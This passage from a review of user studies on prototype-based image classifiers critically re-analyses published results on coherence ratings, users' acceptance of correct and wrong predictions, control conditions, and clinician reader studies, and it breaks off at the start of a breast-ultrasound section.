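An automatic procedure searched PIP-Net's prototypes for those whose patches fell into clearly separate groups, and the researchers showed participants the ten most extreme cases per dataset. The high percentages in the first column therefore show that people usually agree with the procedure about these cases, not that nine out of ten of PIP-Net's bird prototypes mix concepts. To find out how common mixed prototypes are, the researchers would have had to include some that the procedure considered consistent, or a random selection.

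The wording also made it easy to call a prototype inconsistent, because a determined participant can split almost any set of patches into two groups, for example by colour or by the direction the bird is facing, even if they all show a head. But participants who called a prototype inconsistent then had to sort another screen full of patches, which gave those in a hurry a reason to call it consistent. It is hard to know which influence was stronger. People did work quickly, making about 95 to 120 decisions each in six to ten minutes, or one every three to five seconds.

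Participants' agreement in sorting the patches is the best evidence that the mixtures on CUB and Cars were real. They chose their own concepts A and B, yet put almost nine out of ten patches in the same groups. On Pets, they agreed only half the time. Michalski and colleagues think many of the Pets prototypes contained more than two concepts, so participants picked different pairs. Individual judgments also varied much more on Pets than on the other datasets.

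The comparison after the split is weaker evidence. The screen told participants that the lower group of images "was generated based on your classification", and the original group was always at the top. Participants who had just spent several minutes sorting patches had a reason to prefer the result. The study had no control condition, such as prototypes split at random by the software, and no version in which participants didn't know which set was new. Participants could also correctly call a set "more consistent" when it still mixed two things, if the original mixed three. Splitting therefore probably helps, but the ratings don't show by how much.

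### Clear prototypes, wrong matches and wrong predictions

Sinhamahapatra and colleagues also inspected the matches themselves and found that their networks sometimes matched a recognisable prototype to the wrong part of a test photo. ProtoPNet matched a prototype of a snowmobile's skis to wheels, tracks and whole vehicles. A prototype of a rusty blackbird's neck matched eyes and beaks as well as necks. A user who rated only the prototypes would probably approve of both. The Carleton workers' answers had shown the same difference between prototypes and matches.

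The DisParQ retrieval test can detect such cases, because a wrong match leads participants to the wrong region. Even with DisParQ's own prototypes, 31% of the answers differed from the model's. This figure can't be used to tell whether the person misunderstood the prototype or the model matched it badly.

The marked region may also not show everything that contributed to the match. A location deep inside a network can depend on a much larger area of the photo than the patch displayed. According to Sacha, Jura and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations*, a prototype's activation therefore often depends on parts of the image outside the marked region, which can mislead people about what the prototype stands for. Someone may correctly recognise a beak in every patch of a row while the network responds partly to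 the water around the bird. Neither a rating nor a retrieval question would reveal this, since both concern only the marked regions.

A coherent prototype can also support a wrong prediction. The snow in ProtoTree's path to "snowmobile" is easy to recognise and is a useful clue as long as most photos of snowmobiles contain snow, but it would also count in favour of "snowmobile" in a photo of a tank in winter. Pardyl and colleagues acknowledge in their ethics statement that "even visually coherent concepts may encode spurious correlations".

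Conversely, a network can be accurate without coherent prototypes. Sinhamahapatra and colleagues trained ProtoPNet on artificial images of simple shapes, such as cubes, cones and spheres. All the prototypes of one class showed background, yet the network classified the test images with high accuracy. Michalski and colleagues report that splitting the ten most mixed prototypes on CUB made them purer, with more of their patches showing the same body part, while the network's accuracy stayed at 84.3%.

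The Fraunhofer, DisParQ and YoursProtoP studies did not ask participants whether a prediction was right. The DisParQ study comes closest to testing whether clear prototypes help people notice errors, because the researchers drew its photos at random from test sets, and the model probably misclassified some of them. If people find the matching region as easily on the misclassified photos as on the others, clear prototypes do not help them notice errors.

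## Correctness tests run by the authors of newer prototype methods: EPIC and ProDG

Some developers of prototype methods have gone beyond testing coherence and used HIVE's tasks to test whether people can judge their own methods' predictions, or at least follow them. They kept the agreement task almost the same, but their distinction task offered two candidate classes instead of four, and participants usually had to name the model's answer instead of the true class. Jacek Tabor of Jagiellonian University in Kraków co-wrote four of these papers, on LucidPPN, InfoDisent, EPIC and ProDG, which helps explain why the same tasks and figures recur in them.

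### Choosing between the model's top two classes

Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2023) introduced the two-class version in *This Looks Like Those* to test ProtoConcepts, a method that tries to make ProtoPNet's prototypes less ambiguous. In ProtoConcepts, a prototype is a ball in the network's feature space instead of a single point. Users see several training patches from inside the ball and can look for what the patches have in common.

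The researchers picked ten CUB test photos at random and took the two classes that the network scored highest for each. Workers on Mechanical Turk saw the matched prototypes for both classes, without the probabilities, and chose the class they thought the model was predicting. One group saw prototypes from ProtoConcepts and another saw prototypes from ProtoPNet, with about 49 people in each. The ProtoConcepts group chose correctly 62.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The ProtoPNet group chose correctly 51.5% of the time, which is no better than guessing.

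Recruiting a new group for ProtoPNet makes the comparison between the two displays fair, but the test used only ten photos. Like the Carleton simulation task, it scores people on whether they choose the model's answer, and the model may have been wrong on about two of the ten photos. A participant who recognized the runner-up as the true species and chose it would have been marked wrong.

Pach, Lewandowska and colleagues (2024), in *LucidPPN*, avoided this conflict by using only photos that the networks had classified correctly. LucidPPN splits each prototype in two: one part of the network processes a grey version of the photo, and another processes only its colours. The display shows grey patches beside a colour bar, so a user can see, for example, that a head has the right shape but the wrong colour. Thirty Clickworker participants answered ten questions with LucidPPN's explanations, and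 another 30 did so with PIP-Net's.

| Method | Chose the model's class | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| LucidPPN | 67.9% | 16.9 points |
| PIP-Net | 60.0% | 18.1 points |

The difference has a p-value of 0.044 in a one-sided test, which counts only a result in LucidPPN's favour as evidence. A two-sided test would give about 0.09. Separating colour from shape may help, but 30 people per method are too few to be sure. Because the study left out misclassified photos, it can't show whether either display helps people notice an error.

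### EPIC: prototypes for an ordinary classifier

*EPIC* (Borycki, Trędowicz and colleagues, 2025; published in the AAAI conference proceedings in March 2026) added prototypes to image classifiers that other people had already trained. EPIC isn't a part-prototype network, because the classifier doesn't compute its answer by matching patches. The prototypes come from the channels of the classifier's last layer, each of which maps where a learned feature occurs in the photo.

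In an ordinary network, a channel usually responds to a mixture of things. EPIC therefore learns a matrix that remixes the channels. For a channel $k$, it finds the location where the channel responds most strongly, lists the values of all channels there as a vector $p$, and calculates

$$\text{purity} = \frac{p_k}{\lVert p \rVert}$$

Suppose two channels have the values 3 and 4. Their vector has length 5, so the purity of the second channel is 0.8. A rotation can turn the values into 0 and 5, which raises that purity to 1. EPIC trains the matrix to raise purity and applies the inverse matrix to the classifier's final weights, so every class total stays the same. On ImageNet, the ResNet-50 network was 80.8% accurate both before and after the change.

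EPIC shows a channel as a prototype by displaying the five training images, from any class, that activate it most, with a box around the active region in each. High purity means that one channel dominates at the chosen location, not that people will recognise what the images have in common.

Borycki and colleagues recruited 60 people for CUB and 60 for ImageNet through Clickworker. Participants were 18 to 60 years old, with an average age of 35, and received €2 for a 20-question survey with a 30-minute limit. The team drew the survey's photos at random from the test sets. They excluded people who gave the same answer to every question and replaced them until they had 60 valid responses per dataset.

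### EPIC's agreement task

Participants saw a photo with the model's explanation and chose one of HIVE's four answers. The on-screen text described the explanation as one "that the model gave to justify its decision". This wording may have encouraged participants to accept the prediction.

When the model's prediction was right, participants' share of correct answers was 0.637 for ImageNet and 0.611 for CUB. When it was wrong, the share was only 0.447 and 0.294. The next table converts these shares into acceptance rates and adds the sensitivity $d'$, calculated from the pooled rates as for HIVE. The Grad-CAM row comes from HIVE. Struski, Rymarczyk and Tabor (2024) had run the same task for *InfoDisent* with 60 people per dataset. InfoDisent also remixes the channels of a trained network, but it replaces the final classification step and so changes some predictions.

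| Method and dataset | Accepts right predictions | Accepts wrong predictions | Judgments correct, if half the predictions are right | Sensitivity (d′) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EPIC, CUB | 61.1% | 70.6% | 45.3% | −0.26 |
| InfoDisent, CUB | 80.7% | 57.3% | 61.7% | 0.68 |
| EPIC, ImageNet | 63.7% | 55.3% | 54.2% | 0.22 |
| InfoDisent, ImageNet | 60.2% | 44.7% | 57.8% | 0.39 |
| Grad-CAM, ImageNet | 70.8% | 55.2% | 57.8% | 0.42 |

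On the bird photos, EPIC's participants accepted wrong predictions more often than right ones, by 9.5 points. This gap may be partly due to chance. The article doesn't report how many predictions were wrong, but the gap is probably 2 to 2.5 times its standard error. The result provides no evidence that participants could tell right predictions from wrong ones, and some evidence that the display misled them.

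Suppose a classifier is right on 79% of bird images, about the same as one of the networks Borycki and colleagues explain, and a user accepts its predictions at the rates in the table. Only 76% of the predictions the user accepts would be right, so the user would do better to ignore the explanations.

Borycki and colleagues describe the outcome more mildly, reporting that participants showed statistically significant confidence in the correct predictions but had difficulty identifying the incorrect ones, as in studies of other explanation methods. "Significant" here only means that the acceptance rate differed from 50%. A group that accepted 61% of all predictions without looking at the explanations would also pass that test on the correct ones. To find out whether people notice errors, the researchers would have had to test whether the acceptance rates for correct and incorrect predictions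 differed.

In the InfoDisent paper, Struski and colleagues also use random guessing as the baseline, and conclude that participants were significantly less overconfident than it. This is true for ImageNet, where participants accepted 44.7% of the wrong predictions, but not for CUB, where they accepted 57.3%.

EPIC may have done poorly on birds partly because its images need not show the predicted species. In HIVE, participants given heatmaps judged predictions better once they also saw photos of that species, and an EPIC participant may see none. But this can't be the whole explanation, because InfoDisent chooses its images in much the same way and its participants did much better. The two studies also differed in their photos and in the networks' predictions, so we can't tell which difference mattered.

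### EPIC's top-two task

In the second task, participants saw a photo with the explanations for the model's two highest-scoring classes and chose the class the model had selected. They were right 56.8% of the time on ImageNet (p = 0.0008) and 55% on CUB (p = 0.009), where guessing gives 50%.

The p-values are consistent with about 600 answers per dataset, or ten per participant. With that many answers, a small advantage over guessing can be statistically significant. A score of 55% is 330 correct answers, 30 more than expected from guessing. Borycki and colleagues accurately conclude that EPIC improves users' understanding "beyond mere chance levels", but the improvement is small.

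### Figures copied from other studies

The results table for EPIC's top-two task lists five other methods, but Borycki and colleagues report no new groups of participants for any of them. The InfoDisent figures are identical to those in the InfoDisent paper. The figures for the other four methods have asterisks, which the table doesn't explain. Struski and colleagues had used the same asterisks to mark figures taken from Ma and colleagues and from Pach and colleagues.

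| Method | Correct on CUB | Who ran the test | People | Photos | What the number after "±" measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 51.5% ± 5.2 | Ma and colleagues | about 49 | Random test photos | Uncertainty of the average |
| ProtoConcepts | 62.1% ± 5.4 | Ma and colleagues | about 49 | Random test photos | Uncertainty of the average |
| PIP-Net | 60.0% ± 18.1 | Pach and colleagues | 30 | Only correctly classified photos | Differences between participants |
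| LucidPPN | 67.9% ± 16.9 | Pach and colleagues | 30 | Only correctly classified photos | Differences between participants |
| InfoDisent | 64.7% ± 13.1 | Struski and colleagues | 60 | Random test photos | Apparently differences between participants |
| EPIC | 55.0% ± 49.7 | Borycki and colleagues | 60 | Random test photos | Variation among single answers |

The numbers after "±" in the last column measure different things, though Borycki and colleagues label them all, including those they copied, as standard deviations. Their own figure of 49.7 points is the standard deviation of single answers, each scored 0 or 1, and it would be close to 50 for almost any group that scores near chance. Ma and colleagues describe their 5.4 points as 1.96 standard deviations, but their p-values only fit if it is 1.96 standard errors, half the width of a 95% confidence interval. The standard deviation between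 their participants was then about 19 points. A reader of the combined table would wrongly conclude that answers about ProtoConcepts were nine times as consistent as answers about EPIC.

The scores are not comparable either. Pach and colleagues used only photos with correct predictions, so a participant who always recognised the better-matching species would have scored 100%. On random test photos, the same participant would lose points whenever the model ranked the true species second. LucidPPN's lead over EPIC may therefore come partly from easier questions.

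ProtoPNet's scores can differ widely between studies. HIVE's participants picked the right species out of four 54.5% of the time. If their mistakes had been spread evenly over the three wrong species, this would equal about 78% in a choice between two species. The true figure would be lower, because the closest wrong species probably attracted more of the mistakes. Ma and colleagues' participants chose between two species and were right 51.5% of the time. The two teams used different ProtoPNet models, photos and questions, which may have changed the score by as much as the methods in the table differ from one another.

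The copied figures don't seem to have helped the developers here. EPIC has the second-lowest score on CUB, and its lead of 3.5 points over ProtoPNet is about as large as its standard error. The team deserves credit for reporting this result. Still, readers choosing between EPIC and InfoDisent can't tell from the table whether EPIC really does worse.

Testing the methods together would solve this problem. Pardyl and colleagues had every participant judge all three of their methods, so differences between groups could not affect the comparison. At EPIC's rate of €2 per person, adding a group of 60 for one rival method would have cost €120 before fees.

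### ProDG: generated images as prototypes

In May 2026, five of EPIC's seven researchers presented *ProDG*, a method that makes prototypes without photos. EPIC has to search a dataset for images that activate each channel, which is impossible when, for example, a hospital can't release its scans. *ProDG* instead generates the images with FLUX.1-schnell, a text-to-image model.

The method generates images from each of the classifier's class names and finds the name whose images give each channel the highest purity. It then adjusts the numerical version of that name until the generated images activate the channel as purely as possible. Another training term keeps the images for one channel from all looking the same.

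A ProDG prototype is therefore a generated picture with a box around the active region, not a patch of a training photo, so the user compares the test image with an object that never existed. This may not matter for a tortoise, since the picture only has to show a shell, but a user telling apart two similar sparrows depends on the generator to draw the streaks on the breast correctly. The researchers acknowledge that the method may fail to produce valid prototypes for concepts outside the generator's range, and that specialised fields would need a specialised generator.

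The team ran its user study as a Google Forms questionnaire. Participants were unpaid, had no time limit and read an illustrated guide first. For each question, they judged three photos from ImageNet and three from CUB. They rated, from 1 to 5, how similar a prototype was to the photo, whether its feature was visible in the photo, and how coherent a row of prototypes was. They also chose between sets of prototypes. The paper's account of the study omits the number of participants and the results of the ratings.

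A later paper suggests what such ratings can look like. Adamczyk, Zapala and colleagues (2026), in *PiPS*, adapted the approach to semantic segmentation, in which a network labels every pixel of a photo. Two of the researchers had worked on EPIC. They asked 26 people the same kinds of questions and obtained these averages:

| Question | Average rating (1 to 5) | p-value against a rating of 3 |
|---|---|---|
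| Is the prototype similar to something in the photo? | 3.15 | 0.043 |
| Do the prototypes in a row form a coherent idea? | 3.56 | 3 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Is the prototype's feature visible in the photo? | 3.60 | 1 × 10⁻¹⁰ |

Adamczyk and colleagues treat 3 as neutral and report that all three averages are significantly above 3. But on the similarity question, a 3 meant "partially similar", so an average of 3.15 means people found the prototypes only slightly more than partially similar. They also appear to have calculated the p-value of 0.043 as if all 156 ratings were independent, although each person gave six. The ratings are again lowest for similarity, the question on which the "this looks like that" claim depends.

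### A random explanation as the opponent

In ProDG's main correctness test, participants saw two explanations for a photo, one based on the most strongly activated classes and one on randomly selected classes, and chose the one that matched the photo better. On ImageNet, they chose the explanation based on the most strongly activated classes 73% of the time, compared with 50% expected from guessing (p = 0.00003). Accuracy was lower on CUB, which the researchers expected because its species look alike.

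The published accuracy of 73% and its p-value are consistent with roughly 60 to 80 answers, which would mean about 20 to 27 participants at three ImageNet photos each. With that few answers, the true accuracy could be anywhere from the low sixties to the low eighties.

The results table lists the 73% beside 57% for EPIC and 59% for InfoDisent. The two lower figures are rounded from the earlier papers' top-two tasks, where the rival explanation was for the class the network ranked second. In ProDG's test, the rival class was chosen at random. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so participants might see a photo of a snake with one explanation showing snakes and another showing military vehicles. The 73% therefore doesn't show that people understand ProDG's explanations better than EPIC's. If anything, it is surprising that participants got more than a quarter of such easy questions wrong.

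Choosing between a strongly activated class and a random one is also a poor test of whether people catch errors. Networks usually confuse similar things, so if a classifier mistakes one kind of snake for another, the prototypes of the wrong snake still look far more like the photo than those of a random class. A person could answer every question correctly without noticing any wrong predictions.

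Participants also compared ProDG, InfoDisent and EPIC by choosing the set of prototypes that best explained the photo. This comparison doesn't rely on copied figures, since the same people judged all three methods. The average ranks, where 1 is the best, were 1.85 for ProDG, 1.95 for InfoDisent and 2.20 for EPIC. According to the paper, ProDG differed significantly from InfoDisent, and InfoDisent from EPIC, but ProDG did not differ significantly from EPIC. That can't be right, because the test applies one threshold to all the gaps, and the gap between ProDG and EPIC is the largest. The researchers probably misread their diagram, in which a line connects methods that do *not* differ significantly. If so, people significantly preferred ProDG to EPIC, and InfoDisent did not differ significantly from either.

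A preference for one set of images doesn't show whether that set helps people judge a prediction. The agreement task, which the team had already used for EPIC, would have tested this at least in part. The ProDG study didn't include it, so it is unknown whether people shown generated birds would reject more than the 29.4% of wrong predictions that EPIC's participants rejected.

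## Studies with a control condition: matched patches, nearest neighbours and example states

HIVE and the EPIC study measured how often people accept wrong predictions, but neither had a group that judged predictions without explanations. *Visual correspondence-based explanations improve AI robustness and human-AI team accuracy* (Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen, 2022), from Auburn University, included such a group. It tested a related kind of explanation, in which boxes link parts of the new photo to parts of similar training photos.

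### Classifiers that vote with training photos

kNN, the simplest of their classifiers that give explanations, finds the 20 training photos whose features are closest to the new photo's and predicts the most common species among them. If eight of the 20 show a Western Gull and no other species has as many, it predicts Western Gull with 40% confidence.

The two correspondence classifiers, EMD-Corr and CHM-Corr, take the 50 closest training photos and rank them again by comparing patches. Like ProtoPNet on CUB, they divide a photo into a grid of 7 by 7 cells. CHM-Corr uses a separate network to find the counterpart of each patch $q_i$ of the new photo $Q$ in a training photo $G$. It then drops the patches that matter little and adds up the similarities of the five best pairs:

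$$\text{score}(Q, G) = \sum_{(i,j) \in L} \cos(q_i, g_j)$$

Here $L$ is the set of five pairs, and the cosine measures how similar two feature vectors are. EMD-Corr chooses its five pairs with the earth mover's distance, the smallest total change needed to turn one set of patches into another. Both methods predict the species by a vote among the 20 highest-ranked photos.

The display shows up to five training photos of the predicted species, with boxes around the five matched patches in each. Like ProtoPNet, these classifiers use the matches to calculate their predictions, but they have no learned prototypes and select training photos separately for each photo they classify.

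### Six displays, one of them without an explanation

Each participant used one of six displays:

- **No explanation.** An ordinary network, ResNet-50, gave its answer and its confidence.
- **Nearest neighbours.** kNN's answer came with up to five training photos of the predicted species.
- **Matched patches.** EMD-Corr and CHM-Corr each had a display with photos and boxes.
- **The same photos without boxes.** EMD-NN and CHM-NN hid the boxes and changed nothing else.

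The last two displays are the most useful controls because they separate the effect of the marked matches from that of the training photos.

Nguyen and colleagues recruited native English speakers on Prolific and paid them $13.50 an hour. On CUB, participants practised on five examples and then had to answer five qualifying questions correctly before judging 30 predictions. The photos came from 300 right and 300 wrong predictions for each classifier. About 60 people used each display, with 355 in total for CUB and 354 for ImageNet.

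Before each CUB question, participants in every group saw the name of the predicted species and six photos of it. They also saw the classifier's confidence. Because the group without explanations could compare the bird with the photos, the objection that kept Kim and colleagues from adding a control group to HIVE does not apply here.

The next table gives the results for CUB. The paper reports some of the rates, and the others can be calculated from its overall accuracy and acceptance figures because half of the predictions were wrong. Sensitivity and bias are calculated from the pooled rates, as for HIVE.

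| Display | Accepts right predictions | Accepts wrong predictions | Judgments correct | Sensitivity (d′) | Bias (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 89.9% | 58.8% | 65.5% | 1.05 | −0.75 |
| Nearest neighbours (kNN) | 96.3% | 66.8% | 64.8% | 1.35 | −1.11 |
| EMD-NN (no boxes) | 92.9% | 64.6% | 64.1% | 1.09 | −0.92 |
| EMD-Corr (boxes) | 84.9% | 49.7% | 67.6% | 1.04 | −0.51 |
| CHM-NN (no boxes) | 92.7% | 61.2% | 65.7% | 1.17 | −0.87 |
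| CHM-Corr (boxes) | 86.0% | 46.6% | 69.7% | 1.17 | −0.50 |

### The boxes made people stricter

Participants who saw boxes judged more predictions correctly than any other group, and Nguyen and colleagues report that the differences are statistically significant. With CHM-Corr, the boxes lowered acceptance of wrong predictions by almost 15 points and of right ones by almost seven. The figures for EMD-Corr are similar. This is good evidence that marked matches can reduce overtrust, since the groups with and without boxes saw the same classifier's answers and the same training photos.

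This result is much weaker evidence that the boxes helped people tell right predictions from wrong ones. Sensitivity hardly changed, at 1.17 with and without boxes for CHM-Corr and about 1.0 to 1.1 for EMD-Corr. The bias did change, as participants became less ready to say yes. In a test where half the predictions are wrong, people who say yes too often improve their score just by becoming stricter. If the CHM-NN group had kept its sensitivity and adopted the CHM-Corr group's threshold, it would have accepted about 86% of the right predictions and 47% of the wrong ones, which is what the CHM-Corr group did.

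This calculation assumes that people's impressions of right and wrong predictions follow two bell curves of the same width. The gap between the two acceptance rates is more favourable to CHM-Corr's boxes, since it grew from 31 to 39 points with them. Acceptance of wrong predictions fell by a larger proportion than acceptance of right ones, so participants evidently didn't reject predictions at random. A stricter threshold would have the same effect, however, because people would reject the predictions they were least sure about. A group that saw the photos without boxes, along with a warning that many answers were wrong, would show whether the boxes do more than a warning.

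Nguyen and colleagues suggest that people with boxes rejected more predictions partly because the re-ranked photos are more varied than kNN's, which by design look like the new photo whether or not the prediction is right. The paper's controls show that variety can't be the main reason. Participants accepted 66.8% of the wrong predictions with kNN and 61.2% with CHM-NN, which used the same varied photos without boxes. Participants who saw the boxes accepted 46.6%.

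The other suggestion is that people lose confidence when they see boxes around background and other uninformative patches. This also fits the lower acceptance of correct predictions. If so, untidy matches reduce overtrust partly by making the classifier look bad. Testing this would have required a group that saw boxes in random places.

### What the comparison with no explanation shows

Participants shown CHM-Corr explanations judged 69.7% of predictions correctly, about four points more than participants without explanations, and accepted wrong predictions 12 points less often. Participants shown kNN explanations accepted wrong predictions eight points more often than the group without explanations. Whether explanations reduce or increase overtrust therefore seems to depend on the display.

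These comparisons are less reliable than the ones with and without boxes. Each group judged a different classifier's answers on a different sample of photos, so some of the difference may come from how obvious the mistakes were. Nguyen and colleagues raise this problem themselves when they discuss ImageNet. An earlier study by two of them, which used one classifier for all its displays, had found that nearest neighbours helped people on ImageNet. In the 2022 study, the ImageNet group without explanations did best:

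| Display | Judgments correct on ImageNet | Accepts any prediction |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 81.6% | 60.4% |
| EMD-Corr | 78.9% | 64.9% |
| CHM-NN | 77.6% | 68.9% |
| CHM-Corr | 77.2% | 67.5% |
| Nearest neighbours (kNN) | 75.8% | 69.6% |

The boxes made no significant difference on ImageNet. People already know what a tow truck looks like, so they can judge the prediction without help, and an explanation can lead them to a wrong judgment. In one example from the paper, both ResNet-50 and EMD-Corr classified a tow truck as a cab. All the participants without an explanation rejected the answer, but half of those who saw EMD-Corr's training photos accepted it.

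The experiment also shows that people made little use of the confidence score. Nguyen and colleagues list how many right and wrong predictions fell below each level of confidence in the trials without explanations. On CUB, someone who accepted every prediction with a confidence of at least 90% and rejected the rest would have judged about 81% of them correctly. The participants saw the same scores and judged 65.5% correctly. The 90% threshold is the best of those listed and was chosen with hindsight, but thresholds of 85% and 95% would also have given almost 80%. No display of photos or patches brought people near 80%.

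### Results when most predictions are right

The classifiers in the study were right on 83% to 86% of CUB's test photos. The next table applies each group's acceptance rates to photos classified at that accuracy.

| Display | Classifier's accuracy | User's judgments correct |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 85.8% | 83.0% |
| Nearest neighbours (kNN) | 85.5% | 87.1% |
| EMD-NN | 85.0% | 84.2% |
| EMD-Corr | 85.0% | 79.7% |
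| CHM-NN | 83.3% | 83.6% |
| CHM-Corr | 83.3% | 80.5% |

The displays rank in almost the reverse order of the experiment. As in the HIVE calculation, being strict about accepting predictions no longer helps, and the kNN display does best although its users accepted the most wrong predictions. The boxes help CHM-Corr's users only if the classifier's accuracy is below about 69%. The calculation again assumes that people keep the same acceptance rates when most predictions are right.

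Nguyen and colleagues ran a related calculation in which the classifier decided alone whenever its confidence was above a threshold, and the participants' judgments counted for the remaining photos. On CUB, this raised accuracy by only 0.02 points on average compared with using the confidence threshold alone. The most accurate team, at 87.45%, used ResNet-50, the classifier without explanations. On the bird photos, there is almost no evidence that explanations helped such teams, although the paper's title claims better accuracy for teams of people and AI.

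### Photos from rival species

*PCNN* (Nguyen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested a display that puts photos of other likely species beside a photo of the predicted one. The method, probable-class nearest neighbours, takes the species that the classifier ranks as most likely and finds the training photo of each that is closest to the new photo.

The classifier also uses these photos to correct its answers. A second network, the comparator, scores how likely two photos are to show the same species, and the program multiplies that score by the classifier's original probability. In one of the paper's examples, the photo shows a Lazuli Bunting:

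| Species | Classifier's probability | Comparator's score | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indigo Bunting | 57% | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Blue Grosbeak | 24% | 0.36 | 0.09 |
| Lazuli Bunting | 16% | 0.98 | 0.16 |

The original classifier would have answered Indigo Bunting, and the correction makes the answer right. On CUB, it raised accuracy from 85.8% to 88.6%.

In the user study, one group saw five photos of the predicted species, much like the 2022 kNN display. The other group saw one photo from each of the five most likely species. Both groups did the agreement task, which the paper calls the distinction task. Participants were volunteers from the researchers' university, and the only screening was to exclude anyone who didn't finish all 30 questions. The main text reports that 33 people saw one species and 27 saw five. The appendix gives 35 and 25, but the reported totals of 990 and 810 judgments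 match the main text at 30 per person.

| Display | Accepts right predictions | Accepts wrong predictions | Judgments correct | Sensitivity (d′) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five photos of the predicted species | 91.0% | 77.7% | 54.6% | 0.58 |
| One photo each of five likely species | 79.8% | 50.7% | 64.6% | 0.82 |

Showing the rivals lowered acceptance of wrong predictions by 27 points and of right ones by 11. The ten-point gain in correct judgments slightly overstates the effect, because 53% of the predictions the first group judged were wrong, compared with half in the second. With equal numbers of right and wrong predictions in both groups, the gain would be about eight points, still much more than chance would produce. As with the boxes, most of the change was in how readily people said yes. Sensitivity also rose, but with about 30 people per group the increase could be due to chance.

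Participants accepted half of the wrong predictions, even though the display often included the right species, which should make errors easier to spot. Before the correction step, the true species was among the classifier's five most likely ones for 97.5% of the test photos, including about four in five of those it misclassified. In ordinary use, where the classifier is right 88.6% of the time, users of this display would judge about 76% of its predictions correctly, compared with about 83% for people who saw only the predicted species.

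The *PCNN* study had no group without explanations, so it shows that one set of example photos led to less overtrust than another, but not whether either is better than none. The closest figure is from 2022, when people without an explanation scored 65.5% on CUB, slightly above the 64.6% for photos of rival species. The two studies recruited different people and used different classifiers, so a one-point difference is too small to interpret. There is still no sign that the new display beats a plain prediction with some photos of the species.

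In the 2022 experiment, kNN's users accepted about 67% of wrong predictions, not the 81.5% that Nguyen and colleagues cite to show how badly the usual display misleads people. The higher figure is the rate at which those users accepted all predictions, right and wrong, so the problem is real but smaller than Nguyen and colleagues suggest.

### Whole states and whole sentences as prototypes

Prototypes can also represent entire cases. Prototype-Wrapper Networks (PW-Nets) explain the choices of agents that learn by trial and error to act in simulated environments. They compare an agent's current situation with examples, which people usually had to pick by hand. *Principal Prototype Analysis on Manifold for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (Vamshi and Yang, 2026) builds on PW-Nets with a method that picks the examples automatically.

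The program records the agent's states, which are its encoded observations of the environment, and the action it took in each. A small network learns to place states with similar actions close together and other states further apart. It also learns one representative vector for each group of actions and replaces it with the nearest recorded state, much as ProtoPNet replaces a prototype with a real training patch. That state becomes the group's single prototype, which for an agent that drives a car could be one complete moment in which it steered left.

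Such a prototype has no marked part, so someone who compares it with the current state doesn't learn whether the agent responded to the bend in the road or to the position of the car. If people do better with example states than without any explanation, that shows typical cases help, but not that "this part looks like that part" explanations do. A state in a simple simulated environment is also far easier to take in than 2,000 patches of birds.

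*PROTOTEX* (Das, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) describes a classifier that detects propaganda in news sentences by measuring how far each sentence lies from 20 learned prototypes. The classifier explains its answer by showing whole training sentences that lie near the most influential prototypes. In a user study, these explanations helped non-experts recognise propaganda. But seeing several manipulative sentences also teaches readers what to look for, whatever the model predicted. Only a comparison with randomly chosen examples can separate this teaching effect from the effect of choosing examples by prototype.

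### How far the results apply to part-prototype networks

Of these displays, CHM-Corr's is the closest to ProtoPNet's, because both mark the matched regions that help decide the answer. The finding that boxes made people reject more predictions could therefore well hold for ProtoPNet, especially since the Carleton workers found most of its matches unconvincing.

Several differences make the size of any effect uncertain. CHM-Corr picks training photos that resemble the new one, while ProtoPNet uses the same prototypes for every photo, however the bird is posed. ProtoPNet's matches may therefore look worse even when its prediction is right, which would make people reject more correct predictions. CHM-Corr also shows five photos, while ProtoPNet has ten prototypes per species. In preliminary tests, Nguyen and colleagues found that displays with more than ten prototypes were too dense for lay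 users. Their participants also saw species names and confidence scores, which HIVE hid.

The 2022 control group offers a rough answer to the question HIVE left open. Without any explanation, it accepted 74% of all predictions on CUB. If a HIVE control group had accepted right and wrong predictions alike at that rate, ProtoPNet's matches would have lowered acceptance of wrong predictions by about 21 points, to 53.6%, and barely changed acceptance of right ones. The prototypes would then have made people more careful, and Kim and colleagues would have been wrong to blame the explanations for the overtrust. But the 2022 group saw a confidence score and a species name, which probably made it more trusting than a HIVE control group would have been, so the effect may be much smaller.

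The image studies of part-prototype networks outside medicine can't settle this. The Carleton study had no group without explanations either, and the tests of ProtoConcepts, LucidPPN and DisParQ only compared one explained method with another. Nguyen and colleagues wrote in 2022 that nobody had yet tested patch-level prototype methods on people, but they overlooked HIVE's tests of ProtoPNet and ProtoTree, although their paper cites HIVE. Their design would suit ProtoPNet because one network could supply the same predictions to every group. One group would see the prediction with photos of the species, a second would also see the training photos that the prototypes come from, and a third would see those photos with the matched patches marked.

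## Clinicians reading scans and EEGs with prototype explanations

Unlike HIVE's participants, who never saw the species' names, clinicians can judge a case without an explanation. For example, a radiologist can judge whether a lump looks malignant, so researchers can measure how well the same person does alone and with the model. Two teams made this comparison, one with breast ultrasound and the other with recordings of brain activity. Two other teams asked radiologists about explanations for lung scans and breast X-rays.

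### Nine radiologists and a breast ultrasound model

Yan, Liang and colleagues (2024) introduced MUP-Net, a medical model closely related to ProtoPNet, in *A domain knowledge-based interpretable deep learning system for improving clinical breast ultrasound diagnosis*. MUP-Net estimates the probability that a breast lesion is malignant from a greyscale ultrasound image (B-mode), one that shows blood flow (colour Doppler) and one that shows stiffness (elastography). It has ten prototypes for each kind of image. It scores matches with ProtoPNet's formula, except that it averages the best few matches for each prototype instead of keeping only the closest.

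The researchers also controlled which lesions could become prototypes. Radiologists rate suspicion on the standard BI-RADS scale, where 3 means probably benign, 4a to 4c increasingly suspicious, and 5 almost certainly malignant. Benign prototypes for the greyscale and blood-flow pictures had to come from lesions rated 3 or 4a, and malignant ones from lesions rated 4c or 5. A biopsy had confirmed every lesion's diagnosis. Users therefore compare the new lesion with clear examples, whereas ProtoPNet may use any patch from a training photo of the right class as a prototype.

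For the reader study, Yan and colleagues drew 120 lesions at random from the test set, 60 benign and 60 malignant. Nine radiologists first judged every lesion on their own, giving a BI-RADS rating and choosing between benign and malignant. They then saw the images again with six matched prototypes, a score for how much each prototype contributed to the prediction, and the model's probability of malignancy, and could change their answers. The table shows how often they chose correctly between benign and malignant.

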